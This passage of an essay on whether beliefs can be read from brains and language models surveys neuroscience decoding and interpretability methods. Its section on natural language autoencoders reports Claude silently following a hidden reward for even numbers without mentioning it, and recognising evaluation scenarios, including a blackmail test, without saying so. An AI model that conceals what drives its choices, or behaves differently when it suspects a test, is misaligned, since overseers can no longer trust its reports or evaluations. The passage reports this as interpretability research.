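Methods that don't require surgery are further behind. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used recordings from 723 people, but they were reading or listening. For imagined words, *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports above-chance results from magnetic recordings, even for people whose data wasn't used in training. Accuracy with electrodes on the scalp remains modest, and *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026)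 notes that nobody has established whether the decoders or the signals are the cause.

### Whose sentences were they?

Researchers can train and test a decoder only if they know what it should output, so they usually supply the content themselves. Tang's participants listened to other people's stories, Horikawa's participants recalled videos, and Kunz's participants silently spoke sentences, most of which the researchers had shown them. A decoder could recover all of this content perfectly without revealing what any participant believed.

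The nearest thing to an attitude in these results is the difference between trying to say a word and only imagining saying it. Kunz and colleagues found similar patterns for the word in both cases, and a separate signal for the intention to speak. Perhaps another signal distinguishes judging that the match is off from only supposing it, but these experiments didn't test for one.

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, distinguishes decoding what someone is thinking now from using brain data to infer lasting traits and dispositions. Ienca's examples of the second are traits like a risk of depression or a certain cognitive style. If beliefs are dispositions, as dispositionalists hold, the second approach might be the better way to find them, but researchers would need to infer a disposition tied to a particular proposition, such as that the office is in King Street.

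### A false fear in mice

A memory that isn't being recalled may not show up in the brain's current activity. Neuroscientists have got round this problem in mice by labelling the cells that are active while a memory forms. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* explains that in specially bred mice, neurons that become active also make a light-sensitive protein, unless the mouse is taking the drug doxycycline. Researchers withdraw the drug only while the mouse is learning, and can later use blue light to make the labelled neurons fire again.

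Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory first used this method to bring back a real fear memory. In 2013, Steve Ramirez and others in the laboratory created a false one. They let mice explore a box and labelled the neurons active in part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They then put the mice in a second box and shocked them while using light to reactivate the labelled neurons. When the mice were returned to the first box, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes the result as a false association between the first box and the shock.

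*The future of integrative neuroscience* describes a later experiment in which researchers gave mice a neutral stimulus while the cells from a recent fear memory were still unusually excitable. The new memory shared some of those cells, and the next day the mice showed fear. Vetere and colleagues (2019) trained mice to respond to an odour they had never smelled, by stimulating the neurons that normally detect it.

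In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice saw some objects only briefly, and a day later they behaved as if they had forgotten where the objects had been. When the researchers reactivated the labelled cells, the mice spent more time exploring an object that had been moved. A list based on ordinary behaviour would have missed this memory, so the experiment gives some support to those who look for stored items.

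None of these experiments established that a mouse believed a definite proposition. A mouse that freezes in the first box might represent that it was shocked there, that the box is dangerous, or that something bad is about to happen. It might also have no representation that could be true or false, just a link between the box and a fearful reaction. Freezing is consistent with all of these, just as the frog's snap was consistent with several contents. Mice also can't talk, so the researchers didn't have to make the new memory fit with what the mouse would say, as Dennett's surgeon had to when giving Tom a belief about a brother in Cleveland.

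The researchers knew the cells had something to do with the first box because the mouse had been there when they labelled them, not because they had worked it out from the cells themselves. To catalogue a mouse's memories this way, they would have to be present, with the drug withdrawn, whenever it formed one.

### The wiring of a fly

A different approach starts with as complete a physical record as possible. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many.

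Researchers have built working models from wiring diagrams of the fly brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire diagram, treated every neuron as the same simple unit, and assumed that connections with more synapses were stronger. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that live flies use to start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used earlier maps of the fly's visual system to model the part that detects motion. They didn't know how strong the connections were, so they set the strengths by training the model to detect motion. The model then matched many recordings from real flies, but building it required knowing what the circuit was for.

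Larger maps have followed. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The project also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Another team mapped the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons.

A wiring diagram leaves out much of the physical state. The number and size of the synapses give only a rough idea of how strongly one neuron affects another. The diagram doesn't show what the neurons were doing at the time, or the levels of chemicals that can change how whole circuits respond. Memory depends heavily on some of these missing details. When a fly learns that a smell comes with a shock, certain connections in a region called the mushroom body become weaker. The diagram shows where those connections are,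 but nobody has used it to find out which smells the fly had learned to avoid.

No published study appears to have used a wiring diagram alone to read out something an animal had learned. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this is possible. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 of them, the median estimate was about a 40% chance that someone could extract a memory from a static map of a brain. Even a complete map with recordings of all the activity might not be enough, since Jonas and Kording had both for a computer chip and still couldn't work out how it functioned.

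### What could go in the catalogue

Decoders could already supply some entries for Hofstadter's probabilistic catalogue. With a decoder trained for enough hours, researchers could record how often particular scenes or words come to someone's mind in particular circumstances. They would still need other evidence to establish which of these the person believed.

A decoder could also help with stored beliefs if researchers asked a question and decoded the silent answer. They could ask Jack who lives in apartment 23-H and record whatever came to his mind in that row of his access table. This might be very useful for someone who can't speak. But Jack would be retrieving the information himself, so the entry would depend on how the question was worded and include his mistakes about his own mind, just as if he had answered aloud.

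Nobody has yet read a belief from a human brain when the person wasn't thinking of it. At any given moment, that describes nearly everything a person believes, including all their tacit beliefs, such as that zebras don't wear overcoats. In the mouse experiments, researchers could sometimes find and reactivate the cells behind a stored memory, but only if they had labelled those cells when the memory formed.

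## What has been read out of artificial neural networks

Researchers with full access to an artificial neural network can record every weight and activation, rerun the network from exactly the same state, and change a single number inside it to see what happens, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. With many commercial models, only the company that built them has this access, so some of the best recent evidence comes from companies studying their own products. If anyone can derive a list of beliefs from a complete low-level state, it should be possible first with artificial networks.

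Most of this research is on language models, which predict text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long row of numbers. It passes these numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts them using information from earlier tokens, and the model's weights determine how. The last layer's numbers for the last token give a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

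### The thought log

Chalmers calls the list he wants a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. After the two lines about winning and the queen, his log for the chess program lists the goal of making that move and then the move itself. An ideal log would also show that the program adopted this goal because of the attitudes in the first two lines, and which mechanisms were responsible.

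In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. A model translating a recipe may have nothing about France in its activations, but its weights could still store the fact that Paris is the capital. Models also get information from their input. If a user mentions that Greg lives in Italy, this affects the activations for the rest of the conversation without changing the weights.

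A full log may be impossible, because there may be infinitely many implied beliefs, but Chalmers thinks a selective log would still be worth having. It could contain only active judgements, only the most significant attitudes, or whatever matches a query. A hospital that uses a system to recommend drugs might request only the judgements the system made about a patient's allergies.

### Probes and the Othello board

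A probe is a small program that answers one question about a network's activations. To build a probe for cats, researchers show the network many pictures and look for a weighted sum of its activations that is high for cats and low for everything else. If the sum also separates new pictures correctly, the activations carry information about cats.

In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues used probes to look for whole propositions. Their network read short texts about a miniature world, and the probes determined from its activations whether, for example, the chest contained the key. Two years later, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, but probes could determine from its activations whether square e4 held a black tile. Each of the board's 64 squares is black, white or empty, so a full set of probes would give 192 yes-or-no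 answers after every move.

A network might carry information that it never uses, as the frog's neurons did about the season. The Othello researchers therefore altered the activations so that they corresponded to a white tile on e4 instead of a black one. The network then made moves better suited to a white tile, which is good evidence that it had something like a belief about e4.

Training a probe requires examples with known answers. These are available for Othello, because the rules determine what is on every square after every move, but not for most of what a language model might believe. Researchers also have to think of each proposition before building a probe for it, so this method can't reveal a belief that nobody suspected.

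### A general mark of truth

Some researchers have looked for an internal sign of truth that would work for any proposition. They give a model many true and false statements and train one probe to tell them apart. If the probe works on topics it wasn't trained on, researchers can use it to test any statement without building another probe, though someone still has to write the statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at each layer of a model, then tested them on versions containing "not". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements. But on the negated ones, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost everything backwards, scoring about 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

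A probe that detected whether the main words in a statement belonged together would give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because the "not" doesn't change whether Paris goes with France. But in the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements handled negation well.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes fail on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this conclusion and proposes that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tests this by comparing models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights on six topics. Anyone using a truth probe to list beliefs therefore has to check which layer it came from, and perhaps which model.

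### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions that a state inside a language model must meet to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. One of these is to ask someone for a probability, x, and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. The expected payment is highest when people report the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for answering 0.7, 75 cents for 0.5 and 70 cents for 1. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

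They propose four conditions, which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state should usually mark true statements as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.95, its negation should get about 0.05.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should mark truth across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in working out what to say.

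At layer 4, the truth probe scores very well on accuracy when tested only on plain statements. It fails on coherence because it classifies a statement and its negation the same way. It also fails on uniformity because the mark it detects reverses its meaning when a statement contains "not". Probes at the middle layers do better on both, although a full test of uniformity would need many more kinds of statement. None of these scores shows that the model uses what the probe has found. To test that, researchers could alter the activations until the probe's output changed, as in the Othello experiment, and check whether the model then treated the statement differently.

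Requiring accuracy serves much the same purpose as charity did in interpreting Karl, since a state that was mostly wrong would be a poor candidate for what the model takes to be true. But people have false beliefs, and a model may too, so the requirement can also mislead. Researchers decide which statements to label true, so a probe may learn to detect what people like them think. If the model had absorbed a popular myth, a probe that marked the myth as false would score higher for accuracy but describe the model's beliefs less well.

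### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Probes read activations, so they miss any stored fact that isn't active. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to try to find where a language model called GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded the activations that led to "Paris". Then they scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and put back the original activations in one place at a time to see which restored the answer. Apart from activations just before the output, those that did the most to restore it were in a middle layer.

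Researchers can then adjust the weights in that layer until the model answers "Rome". This resembles the operation on Tom, whose surgeon tried to give him a brother in Cleveland, but it works better in that the edited model also gives some related answers that fit the edit, such as advising people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome.

However, when later researchers prompted an edited model with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The method also seems to depend on particular words, since the model handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. An access table for the edited model would place the tower in Rome in some rows but not in others, so simply listing "the tower is in Rome" as one of the model's beliefs would be misleading.

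Causal tracing is also slow. A model with 28 layers that reads eight tokens has 224 places where researchers could restore the activations, and testing them all would trace only one fact. Researchers must already know the fact, because they test whether the model answers "Paris" again.

### Thirty-four million features

Sparse autoencoders can find things that nobody thought to look for. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert activations into another form and back. A sparse one uses a very long row of units, nearly all of which are zero at any time. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on a middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The true size of the layer's state is secret, but Chalmers suggests imagining it as about 10,000 numbers per token. The autoencoder replaced these numbers with about 100 active units.

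People could interpret many of these units. One was active mainly for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activity, Claude's replies kept returning to the bridge. Just under half of the units seemed to have a clear meaning, but Claude did the interpreting, so that figure is less certain. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units. The model presumably had information about the others, so a missing unit doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept.

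With a sparse autoencoder, researchers could log which concepts are active at each token. But, as the example of *kill* and *humans* showed, knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to tell which proposition a model represents. A few units may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but there can't be one for every proposition. The 1,000 names and 200 predicates in the earlier example gave 100,100,000 simple thoughts, about three times the number of units. Some units may not stand for concepts either. One was active when Claude flattered the user, but it may not stand for the concept of flattery, since people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

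Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to recover how concepts combine. If a text mentions five people who each live in a different one of five countries, a list of the ten active concepts fits all 120 ways of matching people to countries. Their method uses one probe to find the names and another to find the countries. A third detects which name goes with which country, because concepts that belong together share values in a particular part of the activations. The method produces a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

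These "propositional probes" produce the kind of entry that belongs in a list of beliefs, and nobody has to write out each proposition beforehand. But researchers still have to decide that the list will be about people and where they live. Chalmers suggests combining this approach with sparse autoencoders so that the concepts wouldn't have to come from a fixed list, but he thinks much work remains.

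### Asking one network about another

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one model to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into a prompt with a question, such as whether the text was positive, and train the first model on examples with known answers. It can then answer questions that were not in its training data, so researchers don't have to build a new probe for each one.

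Oracles can be wrong without giving any sign of it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence some of them express in words barely predicts whether they are right. An oracle may also fail to mention something that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

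The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, its answer was a confident but made-up story about brand names.

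Their main method therefore uses no questions. One copy of the model writes a description of some activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activations, and 1 means it is perfect. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

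The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made little difference to the reconstruction, which suggests that it depends on the ordinary meaning of the words rather than on a private code between the two copies. But the descriptions contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. The researchers could measure reliability only for claims about the text, because they had nothing to check claims about the model's thinking against.

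Researchers tested whether editing a description of a model's activations changed what the model did. The instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often.

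This is closer to finding a belief than the Golden Gate experiment was. The edit added only the information that even numbers would now bring a penalty, and the model's choice changed as expected if the model was trying to do well. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the version of Claude that the public uses.

They also looked for signs that Claude had recognised that it was being tested. They examined 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description showed such awareness. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, Claude never said that it was being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the figures. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude openly said it suspected a test in more responses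 than the method flagged. The figures are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how confident Claude was.

A complete log is impractical because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens.

### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the concepts a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's chances of saying each word, now or later. The researchers average these effects over 1,000 texts, so that the result doesn't depend on what any one text is about. Apart from some rescaling, the scores for all the words are

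W × J × h,

where h is the row of activations, J is a table of their average effects on the last layer, and W is the model's own table for turning the last layer into words.

When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" with the part corresponding to "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as expected in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

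The lens captures only a small part of the network's activity. Typically about 25 of its words are meaningfully active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the thoughts that people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing.

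In an experiment with Spanish passages, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Claude believes the passage is in French" would correctly predict its answers to the two questions, but not its behavior on the other two tasks. An accurate list of beliefs would need separate rows for these abilities, as it would for the cyclist who can steer but can't explain how.

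The lens also gives only a collection of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without showing how the model connects them. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A reader who knows the sum can tell what each number is for, but the lens doesn't label 21 as the result of adding 4 and 17. The basic lens also splits concepts that need more than one token, showing "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, as two separate words.

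### Whether language models have beliefs

One argument against calling any of these states beliefs is that language models only predict the next word. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that, for this reason, a basic language model doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to have many true beliefs because these helped. Similarly, tracking what is true could help a model predict text. The Othello network shows that this can happen in a small world, since it learned from lists of moves and came to have and use information about the board.

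Another argument is that models are too unreliable to have beliefs, because they give false answers and their answers to some questions change with the wording. Chalmers replies that people are often wrong too, and that a model which always gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. Where the answers vary, he suggests treating the model as Schwitzgebel treats in-between cases like Juliet. The edited model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome only for some prompts fits this description well.

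Some philosophers think beliefs also require something these systems lack, such as consciousness or understanding. This objection would apply even to a model that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, so better probes wouldn't answer it. Chalmers proposes to avoid the dispute by using the term "generalised propositional attitudes" for states that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Researchers could then log a model's goals and what it represents about the world without deciding whether it has a mind.

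This lets the work go ahead, but it changes what is being listed. If consciousness is necessary for belief and language models aren't conscious, a perfect thought log would contain no beliefs, though it could still help predict what a model will do. The proposal also loosens the criteria for inclusion, so researchers still need to distinguish a model's picture of the world from the other things it represents.

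### Belief or mere information

The methods differ in how much someone has to decide beforehand.

| Method | What someone must choose in advance | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-style probes | Each proposition | Yes or no |
| Truth probes | Each statement | A score for truth |
| Causal tracing | Each fact | Where the model stores or retrieves it |
| Propositional probes | The kinds of things and relations | Propositions |
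| Sparse autoencoders | Nothing | Active concepts |
| Activation oracles | Each question | Sentences, some of them false |
| Natural language autoencoders | Nothing | Sentences, some of them false |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing, but most results are single words | Words the model is ready to use |

The main obstacle for the early methods was having to choose the propositions in advance, which several later methods avoid. None of them covers everything, but a selective log doesn't have to. The methods fail most often at telling a belief from other information in the network. Changing the activations can show that the model uses a piece of information, but that information may be a supposition or an instruction rather than a belief.

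For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "orange", along with words such as "imagine" and "thinking". Claude was following the instruction, not judging anything to be true about oranges. The extra words help show this, and the researchers knew the instruction because they had written it. If the lens showed only "war", and the researchers had no such instruction to refer to, the word could be part of a prediction, a supposition or a plan.

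## Checking a finished catalogue

Suppose someone claims to have a complete catalogue of a woman called Nora's beliefs and the circumstances that bring each one out. A checker could compare the entries with what Nora says and does in new situations, alter her brain to see whether the right entries change, or ask Nora. These tests would expose many bad catalogues, but a catalogue could pass them all without correctly naming her beliefs.

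### Scoring the predictions

The test situations have to be new, because a compiler who had watched Hofstadter's Crab at fifty concerts could copy down the Crab's reactions. The checker also needs many situations, because an entry that gives the Crab a 73.1% chance of a thrill may still be right if the music leaves him numb on one occasion.

Forecasters often score probabilities by squared error. The checker counts a thrill as 1 and numbness as 0, subtracts the probability in the catalogue, and squares the result. A lower average is better. If the true rate of thrills is 0.731 when an enthusiastic listener is present, a catalogue that gives 0.731 has an expected squared error of

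0.731 × (1 − 0.731)² + 0.269 × (0 − 0.731)² = 0.197.

A catalogue that ignores the listener and gives 0.119 has an expected squared error of

0.731 × (1 − 0.119)² + 0.269 × (0 − 0.119)² = 0.571.

Even the correct entry scores above zero, because the description "an enthusiastic listener is present" leaves the Crab's reaction uncertain. Any other probability scores worse on average. The second catalogue scores worse than 0.25, which is what a catalogue that gives 0.5 for everything would score.

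Small mistakes are much harder to detect. An entry of 0.70 has an expected error only 0.001 higher than that of the correct entry, and the checker would need about 800 concerts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. By then the Crab's taste in music would probably have changed. With a complete physical record, the checker could instead work out how he would react to 800 slightly different evenings, starting him from the same state each time.

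The result also depends on which situations the checker chooses. If all the Crab's companions at the test concerts were indifferent, the catalogue that ignores the listener would look perfect. With the earlier mixture of 40% enthusiastic and 60% indifferent listeners, a single entry of 0.364 would match his overall rate of thrills exactly, but its expected squared error would be 0.231, compared with 0.142 for a catalogue that has separate entries for the two kinds of listener.

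### Changing the state

A better test is possible if the catalogue comes with a key linking its entries to parts of the brain. For example, the key to one man's catalogue might link "the office is in King Street" to a pattern of connections. The checker alters the pattern so that, according to the key, it represents Queen Street. If the key is right, the man should take a different train, send his visitors to Queen Street, and still know his brother's name. If he says "Queen Street" when asked but catches his usual train, the pattern affects what he says but doesn't guide the rest of his behaviour.

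This test can make a good entry look bad. If the man has a second copy of the address elsewhere in his memory, he may carry on as before even though the key was right about the first copy. A wrong entry can also pass the test, because the altered part may have a more general job, like the transistors whose removal stopped *Donkey Kong*.

As with language models, even a clean result doesn't show that the information is a belief. The checker also needs situations where believing and supposing lead to different behaviour, such as the cricket fan deciding whether to take his umbrella.

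### Asking Nora

Nora could read the catalogue and mark its mistakes. She would be a good judge of what she is thinking now but a poorer judge of what she thought last month, just as students who changed their minds about busing were poorer judges of their earlier views.

Nora's agreement with an entry would also prove less than it seems to. A catalogue that covers everything she would say already includes her answer to "do you believe this?", so her agreement confirms only one more prediction about her speech. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) describe a similar problem for consciousness in *The Mind's I*. They point out that other people's word isn't enough to confirm that their outward behaviour goes with an inner life, because speech is outward behaviour too.

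Nora's disagreement doesn't necessarily count against an entry, either. The entry might be that she distrusts her sister and would deny it. A compiler who could explain away every denial this way would never have to admit a mistake, so the checker should require the predicted denials in writing before Nora sees any entries.

Reading the catalogue could also change what Nora believes. An entry such as "has never wondered whether her neighbour is honest" would become false as she read it.

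### The same score with other contents

One catalogue might attribute the Crab's thrills to a belief that the music is beautiful, which an enthusiastic friend leads him to form, while a rival catalogue attributes them to a belief that his friend has excellent taste. Both give 0.731 with an enthusiastic friend and 0.119 with an indifferent one, so they get the same score. A checker might tell them apart by bringing along an enthusiastic friend whose taste the Crab despises. But no new bet could distinguish the two readings of Marta and her rain ticket, because they agreed about every bet.

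The compiler could replace every belief in the catalogue with a number. "When the Crab is in state 12, the chance of a thrill is 0.731" would score as well as an entry about beauty, because the calculation uses only the probability and what happened. The checker needs other grounds for accepting the wording, such as what the Crab has heard and learned, or how his other beliefs fit with it. For the same reason, a state in a language model had to meet other conditions besides accuracy to count as a belief.

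### How long the catalogue would be

A compiler could try to avoid disputes about wording by making a table of only what Nora would reply to every possible question. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible ten-word strings. Her replies also depend on what came before, as with the speaker who can think of a word ending in "mt" after hearing "dreamt", so the table needs an entry for every series of questions. There are 10^600 possible series of twenty ten-word questions.

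Most of these strings are nonsense. If only one in a billion billion makes sense, 10^12 questions remain, which still gives 10^240 series of twenty. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table that used one atom per entry would run out at the seventh question.

Rules can make the table much shorter. The rule "Nora adds correctly, but forgets to carry about one time in fifty" covers more sums than anyone could write out. Her brain is also far smaller than the table, yet it produces all her replies. It has fewer than 10^16 connections by common estimates, so a program that simulated them would be long, but far shorter than a table of 10^240 entries.

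Such a program would contain a great deal of information about Nora, but nobody could find out what she believes just by reading it. They would have to run it and ask it questions, much as they would ask Nora. The rule about her sums is more clearly a description, because a reader can understand it without doing any sums. A core of stored beliefs with rules for deriving the rest falls in between. Readers can learn a lot from the core, but if the rules follow Nora's own reasoning steps, anyone who uses them is partly repeating her thinking.

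A story in the introduction to *The Mind's I* illustrates the difference between a description and a copy. A woman stranded on Mars steps into a teleporter, which takes her body apart and beams a molecule-by-molecule blueprint to Earth, where a receiver rebuilds her. The blueprint in transit is a complete physical description of her, but it is hard to believe that the blueprint misses her daughter, as the woman who steps out of the receiver does. A later model of the teleporter leaves the original woman alive on Mars, and Hofstadter and Dennett note that the two women would soon have different memories. A running simulation of Nora would diverge from her in the same way unless it received everything she saw and heard.

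### Block's stored conversations

A table of replies seems more like the blueprint than like the woman, even though it can hold a conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) used his look-up machine to attack the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all.

His programmers write down every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side makes only sensible remarks. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones his Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

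Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until people find out how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. He adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by accident, because looking up a string is too simple a process.

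If Block is right, a catalogue could contain a reply to everything without thinking or naming a single belief. It would pass any conversational test of up to an hour, but changing its state would reveal that it lists replies rather than beliefs. Someone could replace "King Street" with "Queen Street" in one stored conversation without altering any of the others, whereas a person who changed her mind about the office's address would answer many questions differently.

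One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that an hour's test would involve about 10^1500 strings, assuming 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. He also describes a more compact version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each remark. If the judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks, the same assumptions give about 10^750 branches, which is still far too many to store.

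The machine would also fail any test longer than its stored conversations. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years.

Dennett proposed a different repair, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose demands don't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this concedes that the method matters. Human brains might also use methods with exponentially growing demands, and cope only because ordinary conversations are short enough.

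*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion because it holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its inner processes. This reply needs a relevant difference between what the machine and an intelligent person would say. The machine's ignorance of this morning's news isn't enough, because Block's programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard nothing for 25 years. A difference should be easier to find in a longer test, but Block can always imagine a machine with a larger table.

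### Working out Einstein's answers by hand

Block's table records what Aunt Bertha would say but nothing about what happens in her head between a question and her reply. Hofstadter and Dennett's collection also contains a dialogue by Hofstadter, "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", about a book that records Einstein's whole brain. A reader can work out what Einstein would have answered by following the calculations. Nobody had to think of the answers beforehand, so the objection about the programmer's pun doesn't apply.

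If the reader took one second to update each of 86 billion neurons and had to update them all for every thousandth of a second of Einstein's life, working through one second of his thinking would take about 2.7 million years.

The dialogue challenges anyone who is sure that a description could never think. The reader's calculations would follow Einstein's brain activity step by step, even though the book does nothing when closed and the reader may understand none of the physics in Einstein's replies. If thoughts are patterns of activity, as Hofstadter's account of symbols suggests, the same patterns might occur when someone works through the book. Hofstadter and Dennett make a related point about "The Star-Spangled Banner", which would still exist if someone destroyed the copy in the Library of Congress.

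Block is sceptical about machines of this kind. He imagines computers that work out a person's behaviour from the movements of the person's particles, the states of their neurons, or a complete theory of their psychology. In his view, a computer that calculates how particles move when someone does philosophy isn't itself doing philosophy.

Block imagines a robot double of a human, with a tiny person inside who reads only Chinese. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The person inside receives a description of the sounds, uses a Chinese manual of the original human's psychology to deduce that the human would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make that noise. The person inside understands neither the question nor the answer. He thinks the robot has simulated the human's thoughts without having them.

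William Lycan objected to examples like this. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a real brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Looking at the parts of Einstein's book or Block's robot could mislead us in the same way. Block accepts that this changes people's intuitions. He replies that the problem can't arise when one tiny person does all the work, because there aren't many parts to distract anyone, but he admits that his argument is incomplete.

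Block thinks that whether a system thinks depends on whether the causes and effects among its states mirror those among a person's mental states. He therefore disagrees with John Searle, who used a similar example in 1980 to argue that following rules for symbols always falls short of thinking. By Block's standard, Einstein's book may count as thinking. If each neuron had its own page, and a careful reader changed the number on each page according to the numbers on others, the pages would depend on one another in much the same way as the neurons do. The book might then also meet Chalmers's conditions for running a program, though only while someone was working through it. One could still object that the reader causes each change, not the earlier numbers on the pages.

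Whether working through the book produces thoughts affects what kind of evidence it gives the checker. The replies are the same either way, but if thoughts occur, the checker is interviewing a second Einstein rather than only predicting what the first would say.

### What "complete" could mean

A compiler who calls Nora's catalogue complete may mean that it contains every belief she has. One missing belief would refute that claim, but the claim is very hard to confirm, because a checker has to think of a belief before noticing that it is missing. They might also disagree about whether something is missing. If the catalogue doesn't mention that 112 is not divisible by 3, the compiler can say that Nora hasn't worked that out and so doesn't believe it yet.

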